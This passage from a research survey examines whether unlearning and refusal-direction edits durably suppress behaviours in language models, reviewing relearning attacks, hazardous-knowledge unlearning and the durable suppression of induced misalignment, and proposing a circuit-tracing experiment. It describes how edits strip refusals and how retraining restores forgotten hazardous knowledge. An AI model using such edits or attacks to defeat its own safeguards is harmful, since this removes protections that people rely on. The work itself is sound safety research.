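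Complete removal should slow relearning only to the speed of a control model that never learned the behaviour, since the control has nothing left over from it to reuse. If a model relearns even more slowly, the suppression must have done something besides remove the behaviour. It may have damaged the model so badly that it learns everything slowly, or trained it to resist the behaviour.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) varies the weight of one term in an unlearning loss. At a weight of 0.0001, attacks easily recovered the unlearned knowledge. Higher weights made the model less vulnerable, but from 0.01 upwards it also lost accuracy on unseen questions that it should still have answered.

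### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui et al. worked with image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. They made the networks forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, then fine-tuned them for ten epochs on the images they were supposed to keep. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning data contained none of them. Recovery was somewhat weaker when fine-tuning used new images instead of ones from the original training.

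The methods that failed had barely changed the weights. Methods that left a larger Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights generally resisted relearning better. Siddiqui et al. then designed methods to increase this distance. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on the retained images. Another rewards distance directly. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods.

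The noise method fits the reuse explanation well, because noise damages circuits indiscriminately and the repair restores only those needed to classify the retained images. However, the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. A weaker classifier does worse on unusual images regardless of what information it still holds, so some of the apparent resistance may be general damage to the classifier.

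Embedded steering is a shallow form of suppression by this measure. Removing one typical direction out of 4,096 changes a matrix by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6% of its size. If a pattern found in image classifiers also applies to the edited chat models, we expect refusals to return easily.

### Which changes survive retraining

Distance ignores which parts of the model changed. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used principal component analysis to examine activations in Llama-3.1-8B on texts it was meant to forget. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mainly changed the activations along those. For each component v_k, they measured how much of the change retraining undid:

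r_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩,

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. A value of 1 means full reversal. Dominant components often scored above 0.9, and minor ones much lower. A simplified theory, which treats the network as linear for small weight changes, predicts

r_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the component's variance, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If retraining has undone 95% of the change along one component, it has undone only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

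Their method, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which shifts unlearning's changes towards the minor components. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's held-out design, retraining on 80% of the forgotten questions and testing on the rest. As a control, they removed the same number of middle-ranked or random components instead. The table shows accuracy on questions about cyberattacks. All the unlearned models also used an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the weight updates.

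| Components removed before computing the loss | General knowledge (MMLU) | Forgotten questions, before retraining | Forgotten questions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| None | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| 32 dominant | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| 32 middle-ranked | 65.1% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| 32 random | 65.2% | 19.9% | 37.6% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise that scores rose 5.7 points during retraining with the dominant components removed and more than 17 in the two controls. That comparison exaggerates the benefit because the controls started below 25%, the score for guessing among four options, which reflects avoidance of right answers rather than greater ignorance. After retraining, the models scored 6.6 points above chance with the dominant components removed and about 12 in the controls, so the method roughly halved the recovery.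 On biology questions the difference was only about 3 points.

General damage doesn't explain this result, since every model in the table scores about 65% on MMLU. Damage doesn't always slow recovery either. RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on the forgotten texts towards a random vector, cut MMLU to 52.8%, yet retraining brought accuracy on the cyberattack questions back to 54.6%. Adding minor component unlearning to RMU without the earlier technique lowered accuracy after retraining only to 53.9%.

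The slower return doesn't show that less of the old circuit survived. The theory describes how quickly training reverses the suppressing change, and that change could be hard to reverse even if it left the circuit intact.

### Several suppressing mechanisms instead of one

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that ordinary unlearning adds a shared inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten facts in certain contexts. Retraining on some of the facts disables the inhibitor, and the others return too.

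Layered Unlearning is designed to create several inhibitors. It divides the facts into groups A, B and C, then unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. Next it unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally all three. The early stages force the model to treat the groups differently. If later retraining on C disables only the inhibitors that cover C, another inhibitor should still suppress A.

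The experiment used RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and measured the result with questions from WMDP. The table shows accuracy on one group of questions after retraining on another, with the retraining data written as either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Standard, questions | Layered, questions | Standard, text | Layered, text |
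|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

The protection works in only one direction. Retraining on C left accuracy on A near chance, but retraining on A restored C at least as well as it did after standard unlearning. Overall damage can't explain this difference, because both results come from the same layered model.

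However, the model spent three stages unlearning A and only one unlearning C, so it may have lost more of A. Qian and colleagues disagree, claiming that standard unlearning doesn't reach the same result however long it runs. Some knowledge of A seems to have remained, since retraining on text about C raised accuracy on A to 36%. But text about one group may also teach facts from another, and retraining raised accuracy after standard unlearning too.

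In a smaller experiment, Qian and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 4,288 parameters to predict which of three tokens comes next, then made it unlearn the predictions that follow two of them. Relearning one set of predictions raised accuracy on the other from 34% to 78% after standard unlearning, but only from 33% to 53% after Layered Unlearning.

They then copied weights from the layered model into the standard one before relearning. Accuracy on the other set reached only 55% with the layered model's attention weights, but 83% with its input and output embeddings. The swaps hardly changed behaviour before relearning, so in this model the attention weights provide most of the protection. Nobody has located the proposed inhibitors in Zephyr-7B.

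If the inhibitor account is right, durable suppression reflects how many separate mechanisms retraining has to disable, not how little is left to reuse.

### When relearning is harder than learning

Suppression can also add resistance that the original model never had. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first taught models to misbehave, then suppressed the misbehaviour and tried to bring it back. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model learned to follow the hints. Among questions it answered correctly without a hint, it switched to the hinted answer 26.1% of the time before this training and 70.3% after.

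The paper compared several ways of training a model not to follow misleading hints. Supervised fine-tuning used example answers that ignored the hint, while ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. A third method, PEARL, also made the model continue from the opening of a misbehaving answer and rewarded it for recovering. The table shows how often the model followed misleading hints.

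| Suppression method | After suppression | After 2,000 examples of following hints | After 6,000 harmless reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The model trained with PEARL scored 58.7% on questions without hints, slightly above the 57.5% it scored before any of this training, so general damage doesn't explain PEARL's advantage. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL's when the retraining used 2,000 examples of following hints.

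The original model is a rough control because it had never learned the behaviour. Training on 2,000 questions raised its rate to 70.3%, while the same number of examples brought the suppressed models to 36.3% at most. He and colleagues don't present this as a controlled comparison, and the training settings may have differed. If the settings were similar, the suppressed models were harder to teach than the original. Removal alone can't explain that difference, but it could arise if the suppressed models had also learned to ignore hints.

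Fine-tuning on the harmless examples, which came from a public collection of reasoning traces, restored some hint-following even though the examples did not demonstrate it. The rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1%, so the increase may reflect a tendency the model already had rather than a return of the circuit trained on the 2,000 questions.

PEARL had a larger advantage against misalignment that had spread beyond the training task. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-OSS-20B give misaligned answers to 29.5% of unrelated prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples reduced this to 3.8%, but retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2% after the same retraining. Retraining on harmless reasoning data hardly changed the rate with any method. These tests measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether PEARL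 removed the old mechanism or added something that counteracts it.

### Telling resistance from collapse

A retraining test can make a ruined model look well protected. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose measuring how unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to its weights on different kinds of text. For each weight θ_i, they estimate the Fisher information,

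F_i = average of (∂L/∂θ_i)²,

where L is the model's prediction error on a text. Putting the values for all the measured weights into a vector F, they define the shift caused by unlearning as

‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖.

TRIAGE calculates the shift for the forgotten material, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text. The measure doesn't identify circuits. Ataee and Triantafillou note that a shift might reflect removal, suppression or a change of route.

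They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, again using hazardous knowledge, and put eleven of the resulting models through the same retraining.

| Effect of unlearning | Models | Shift on forgotten material | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained on forgotten material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | Up to 0.08% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Mostly on the topic and related material | 5 | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
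| General collapse | 3 | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

Judged by recovery alone, the models in the first and last rows would look equally resistant. Those in the first row had forgotten almost nothing, so they had little to regain. Those in the last row had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at least a hundred times higher.

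To detect collapse, TRIAGE divides the shift on general text by the larger of the other two shifts. A ratio of at least 0.75 indicates broad destruction if the shift on general text is also above 1%. RMU's ratio is 0.24 / 7.05, or about 0.03, and gradient ascent's ratio is 15.26 / 6.86, or about 2.2. The threshold comes from a gap in the observed ratios and might not suit other models.

Across the eleven models, those with a larger shift on the forgotten material tended to recover more (Spearman correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is partly due to three models that had nothing to regain. Recovery in points also depends on how much a model had lost. RMU and a variant of it regained the most, but they had also forgotten the most of the five models in the middle row.

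These two models still show that a large change needn't last. The collapsed models lost 55% to 59% of their original accuracy and ended at chance, so their original accuracy was roughly 56% to 61%. The RMU model therefore lost about 27 to 30 points, and retraining restored 27 of those points. The 7.05% shift changed how the model responded to the material but didn't remove what it needed to answer correctly again.

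### The same behaviour in old and new weights

The clearest test of leftover capability compares models that behave alike but started from different weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a control model on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the control's output probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

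Both students matched the control almost perfectly, so it was impossible to tell from their outputs which one had known Korean. Over 500 steps of training on Korean, the student with the bilingual weights relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the control. The result was the same at every learning rate tested and in a second experiment, where the forbidden skills were multiplication and division. In that experiment, 500 steps was half the number used to train the original model.

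The students had the same architecture, nearly the same outputs and the same relearning data, so the old weights must have caused the difference. General damage probably doesn't explain it, because the slower student matched the healthy control. The result supports the prediction that removing leftovers slows the return, although those leftovers could have been only parts of a circuit.

A developer normally has no such control model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to teacher models, then distilled them into randomly initialised students. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher had unlearned badly. In arithmetic, for instance, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on the permitted skills and still scored 6.8% on the forbidden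 ones.

They also varied how much of the old model survived. Starting from the suppressed model's weights θ_s, they set

θ = (1 − α)θ_s + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. They then trained this damaged model to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. At α = 0 the old weights are intact, and at α = 1 only noise remains. More damage generally costs more computation to repair but gives more resistance to relearning. At the strongest setting, resistance matched that of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. This comes close to a dose-response test of reuse, because the repair restores the wanted behaviour after each level of damage.

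Filtering unwanted material out of the pre-training data should leave even less to reuse, since the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for open-weight language models. In small-scale tests by Lee and colleagues, the control trained without the unwanted material learned it slowly throughout the 500 steps.

Even these models don't relearn from scratch, since training on English can help with Korean, as it helped with French in Luo and colleagues' experiment. A fresh student distilled from a chat model that had been edited to stop refusing would never have had a refusal circuit, but it might still learn to refuse from a few examples if it could recognise harm.

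## Which experiment would tell reuse from rebuilding?

The proposed experiment would trace what produces the refusals that return after a steering edit. It uses mostly published methods, but nobody has run it as a whole. It would put four versions of one chat model through six steps, because no single measurement distinguishes between reversal, reuse and rebuilding.

### Four versions of one model

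The original model refuses harmful requests. The suppressed model is the original after a weight edit that removes the refusal direction d, and the recovered model is the suppressed model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has restored its refusals. The fourth version, a never-learned control, had no refusal training before it received the same SFT.

The control has to come from the same base model as the others. Otherwise attention heads in the same position don't correspond across models, and counting shared heads is meaningless. The closest match would be a model post-trained on the same data minus the refusals. It should also receive the same weight edit, so that d is equally blocked in both models before SFT. The Llama models that Glass and colleagues edited can't be matched this way because Meta hasn't released their post-training data. OLMo models suit the design better, since their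 developers publish the training data.

The amount of training should match too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared models trained with and without added safety examples. Their plain control received 936 updates per task, while the other models received 1,032. To account for this difference, they trained a second control in which the safety examples took up space in each batch but had no effect on the loss. The two controls' average rates of harmful answers differed by at most 3.3 percentage points, which showed that the mismatch made little difference in that study. They could not have established this without the second control.

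### What each explanation predicts

| Step | Reversal | Reuse of the original circuit | Reuse of another circuit | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the old direction d again | Refusals stop | Refusals stop, unless the circuit now writes in other directions | Refusals continue, unless this circuit also writes along d | Either result |
| 2. Extract the refusal direction afresh | Close to d | Close to d, unless the circuit now writes in other directions | Matches another direction that could already control refusal | Matches no direction that could control refusal before |
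| 3. Trace the circuits | Original components and connections | Mostly original ones, far more than in the control | Existing connections outside the main refusal circuit | No more of the original circuit than in the control |
| 4. Copy the new refusal signal into the suppressed model | It refuses | It refuses, perhaps only if the signal is amplified | It refuses, perhaps only if the signal is amplified | It doesn't refuse if the new parts come after the copied signal |
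| 5. Disable a circuit before SFT | Disabling the original circuit slows recovery | Disabling the original circuit slows recovery | Disabling the other circuit slows recovery | Neither slows recovery more than disabling random heads |
| 6. Undo the weight changes group by group | Changes that restore writing along d carry the recovery | Changes within the original circuit carry it | Changes within the other circuit carry it | Changes that create new connections or roles carry it |

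The experiment is likely to show a mix of reuse and rebuilding. If fine-tuning links the original harm detector to refusal in a new way, tracing would show original components in the early layers and new connections after them. It would then be useful to identify where the original circuit ends.

### Removing the old direction and the new one

Step 1 shows whether the recovered refusals still depend on d. Step 2 requires measuring both the angle between the old and new directions and the effect of removing the new one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made both measurements after each stage of training, in unedited models.

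They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. Some runs also included 500 safety examples (350 refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones). In one condition, the model learned to reproduce these replies. In another, called distillation, it learned to match the original model's logits on the same examples. After each task, they extracted the refusal direction again and removed it while the model answered 60 other harmful prompts. The table gives the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

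| Model | Training | Harmful prompts refused | Cosine with original direction | Share of refusals stopped by removing the model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 97% | 1.000 | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks only | 64% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and example replies | 100% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and distillation | 98% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 72% | 1.000 | 42% |
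| Mistral-7B | Tasks only | 15% | 0.737 | −29% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and example replies | 99% | 0.718 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and distillation | 70% | 0.976 | 32% |

The value is negative because refusals rose when the direction was absent, but there were so few refusals to begin with that the increase was about three prompts.

In the Llama model trained on example replies, the new direction still resembled the old one, but removing it stopped hardly any refusals. Someone who measured only the angle between the two directions would probably have inferred that refusal worked much as before. After the first task, removal already stopped only 3% of refusals, and its effect was equally small across three random seeds.

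Ruellan and Benavides-Prado warn against concluding that ordinary training on refusals moved the behaviour to a new mechanism, because a different direction or layer might carry the refusals. They kept the layer and token position fixed. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on refusals, removing a recalculated direction still stopped most refusals. The choice of direction could explain why the two studies disagree.

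Even in the original Llama model, removing the direction stopped only 69% of refusals, whereas Arditi and colleagues stopped nearly all refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe, which may have produced a less effective direction. The trained model may also refuse so firmly that it can lose part of its refusal signal and still decline. Training did make it refuse more in general, raising its refusals of harmless prompts on one test from 4.8% to 24.9%.

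A recovery experiment should therefore search all layers and token positions at each checkpoint, and confirm on the original model that the chosen direction controls refusal. It should also remove d from the recovered model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not need this step because they studied each model's own direction.

### When does an overlap count as reuse?

Step 3 compares the circuits in the original, recovered and control models. The suppressed model rarely refuses, but tracing can still work on it with a continuous score, such as the logit difference between a refusing and a compliant opening.

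All the figures in the following example are invented. A model has 1,024 attention heads. Tracing finds a refusal circuit of 40 heads in the original model and one of 40 heads in the recovered model. If someone had picked both sets at random, they would share on average

40 × 40 / 1,024 ≈ 1.6 heads,

with a standard deviation of about 1.2. An overlap of 25 is therefore far beyond chance, but the table shows why that isn't enough.

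| Compared with the original model's 40 heads | Shared heads, case A | Shared heads, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Random set of 40 heads | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Never-learned control after SFT | 6 | 23 |
| Recovered model | 25 | 25 |

In case A, the recovered model shares 19 more heads with the original than the control does. The model's earlier refusal behaviour apparently caused this difference, so the overlap supports reuse. In case B, the control ends up with nearly the same heads, although it had no refusal circuit to reuse. SFT may build refusal in the same place in either model because it is easiest to build there. Reuse could still have happened in case B, but the overlap isn't evidence for it.

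Heads that are used on almost every prompt can also inflate the overlap. Suppose 20 of the 40 heads in each circuit carry information from the request to the end of the prompt, whatever the request is. Both circuits contain these 20, and the remaining 20 in each add 20 × 20 / 1,004 ≈ 0.4 by chance. The expected overlap is then 20.4, so an overlap of 25 is much weaker evidence of reuse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found components shared between related tasks. One remedy is to identify the heads the model uses to answer harmless questions and leave them out of the comparison.

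### Tracing an unchanged model twice

Two traces of the same model can differ, which sets an upper limit on the overlap to expect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this limit in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts 100 times, traced a circuit each time and compared the results with the Jaccard index,

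J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit.

The average over three simple language tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 40 parts would share about 29. If the same figure held for heads in the invented example, an overlap of 25 heads would be close to what one unchanged model produces. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, so some of the instability comes from circuits that were poor explanations of the behaviour.

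Changing the tracing method has a similar effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared about three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size limited the index to at most 0.36, but three shared connections out of a possible ten is still a poor match. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of 40 heads each would share about 36 heads.

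Prompt wording may also matter. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced circuits in GPT-2 small on 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. Méloux and colleagues found rephrasing much less disruptive, with an average index of 0.799, but they didn't rephrase the agreement task. They also traced one circuit per dataset, while Wu and colleagues traced one per prompt. Either result is a reason to use identical prompts and settings at every checkpoint, and to cover many forms of harmful request.

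More stable methods exist. Wu and colleagues propose a scoring rule that was generally at least as stable as the standard one when they resampled the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines 1,000 random deletions, and its circuits overlapped by more than 0.95 across 40 random seeds even in the least stable of 100 image classes. That test covered vision models, and stability across seeds doesn't guarantee stability across prompts.

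Low overlap does not establish rebuilding either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that both solve the name task perfectly. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500 in the model, and share only 96. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Their search deliberately penalised overlap, so an ordinary trace would be unlikely to find two circuits this different. Still, a trace of a recovered model could find an unfamiliar circuit that was there all along.

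### Checking what the circuits do

The better test is to run each circuit in the other models. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar test within single models, using a task where the model must repeat the token that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They traced 75 circuits in five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were in the training text. Each circuit worked about equally well on all the tokens, even though the circuits looked specialised for common or rare ones. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most token groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

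For refusal, the test would run the recovered circuit in the original model with d removed, while all other connections carry only average signals. If the circuit produces refusals, the model had a working route to refusal before the suppression and something else blocked it. If the circuit fails there but works in the recovered model, SFT must have changed it.

The test should keep only the connections that tracing selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues. Keeping the extra connections could easily hide rebuilding, because if SFT rewired old heads, the test would include the new wiring and make the old circuit seem sufficient.

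They also checked that their tracing method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the models, and the tracing method found the difference in those six. A comparable check for refusal would permanently delete the original circuit's heads before SFT. Any refusals that returned would have to use other heads, and the tracing method should detect that.

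Step 4 uses cross-model patching to find where the change lies. Researchers copy the recovered model's activations into the suppressed model, one layer at a time, until the suppressed model refuses. If the suppressed model's own later layers respond only when the copied signal is made two or three times as strong, SFT probably made an existing response more sensitive. If they don't respond at any reasonable strength, the recovered model probably has new components after the patched layer. Researchers also need to test harmless prompts, because a very strong signal can make the model refuse everything.

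Ablation tests can mislead in two ways. First, self-repair can keep refusals going after the circuit is removed, making the circuit seem unnecessary. Disabling whole groups of heads together and measuring each head's direct contribution to the refusal score help guard against this. Second, removing one circuit can also disable another. When Chen and colleagues kept every connection except those of one circuit, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, about the rate of guessing, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Cutting so many connections can evidently stop a spare circuit from working, so the loss of behaviour doesn't show that the removed circuit was the only one.

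### Exchanging features between models

In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) compare unlearned image classifiers with classifiers never trained on the unwanted data, and then correct the differences directly. The main experiment removed 20 of 100 image classes and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining from scratch on the remaining images. A feature here is a pattern of responses across images that appears in separately trained models.

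They added features that the retrained models had and the unlearned ones lacked, and removed features found only in the unlearned ones. After each change, they trained a new output layer on the altered activations. For the unlearning method SalUn, adding the missing features closed most of the gap in accuracy on flower and pet images, while adding random responses didn't. They also trained output layers on half of the forgotten images and tested them on all of those images. Adding the missing features and removing the extra ones brought the result much closer to that of the retrained model. Removing the same features but adding random responses helped less, so both the removed and the added features seem to matter.

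The same exchange could show which features distinguish a recovered model from the control that never learned the behaviour. It would not trace a circuit, because the added features fed directly into a new output layer and no later layers had to use them.

The work also includes a derivation that explains why a control can behave like the suppressed model and still learn differently. Suppose a model's output is f(x) = Wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) holds its features for input x, and training changes only W. One gradient step of size η on example i changes the output for example j by

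−η (φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ)) gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Two models with identical outputs have the same gᵢ, but they respond identically to training only if the products φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) also match. A suppressed model could thus recover faster than its control for reasons unrelated to its earlier refusals, as the results of Lu and colleagues already suggested.

Dolgova and colleagues also construct a case in which deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data makes retraining learn a feature that the full model never had. A model post-trained without refusals might similarly learn something the original lacks, which could lower its overlap with the original circuit and make the recovered model's overlap look more significant than it is. One control is therefore not enough. In one of their architectures, two retrained models differed so much that an unlearned model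 matched the chosen reference as well as the other retrained model did. They used 20 models per group, which would be expensive for chat models, but even a few controls would show how much the overlap varies.

### Intervening in the training

Step 5 tests candidate spare routes. Researchers can disable the original refusal circuit and rank the remaining heads by how much more important they become, as earlier researchers did for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. They then hold the top-ranked heads at their average output throughout SFT, so that training can't reactivate them, and measure refusal every few dozen updates. The control should be a model with the same number of randomly chosen heads disabled, since losing any heads could slow learning.

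Slower recovery would show that the disabled heads normally contribute to recovery. It wouldn't show that they already formed a complete refusal circuit, because SFT might have used them as parts of a new one. Testing whether the same heads work as a circuit in the original model would help distinguish these cases. If recovery isn't slower, that is only weak evidence for rebuilding, because another existing pathway may have compensated for the disabled heads.

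Step 6 tests which weight changes matter by undoing them. This can show whether a small change outside the edited matrices had a large effect, which the weight measures ρ and rev can't detect because they cover only the edited matrices.

Let θ_s be the weights of the suppressed model, θ_r those of the recovered model, and U_g the change that SFT made to one group of weights, such as the attention matrices in a few layers. With R as the refusal rate, two quantities are informative:

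loss without the group = R(θ_r) − R(θ_r − U_g)

gain from the group alone = R(θ_s + U_g) − R(θ_s).

Both tests are necessary because groups of changes can duplicate or depend on each other. In another invented example, the suppressed model refuses 6% of harmful prompts and the recovered model refuses 61%. Undoing the changes in the middle layers lowers the recovered model's rate only to 55%, but adding only those changes to the suppressed model raises its rate to 46%. The middle-layer changes can therefore produce most of the recovery, and changes elsewhere can largely replace them. The undoing test alone would make the middle-layer changes look unimportant.

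Qian and colleagues used a related method to copy attention weights between two versions of a tiny transformer, but nobody appears to have applied it to a recovered steering edit. The method shows where the changes are, but not whether the mechanism they act on existed before fine-tuning. A change in the middle layers could strengthen an old connection or create a new one, so researchers would still have to examine the same connection in the original model. Weights from two checkpoints may also work badly together, and a drop in refusals is weak evidence if the mixed model no longer answers harmless questions coherently.
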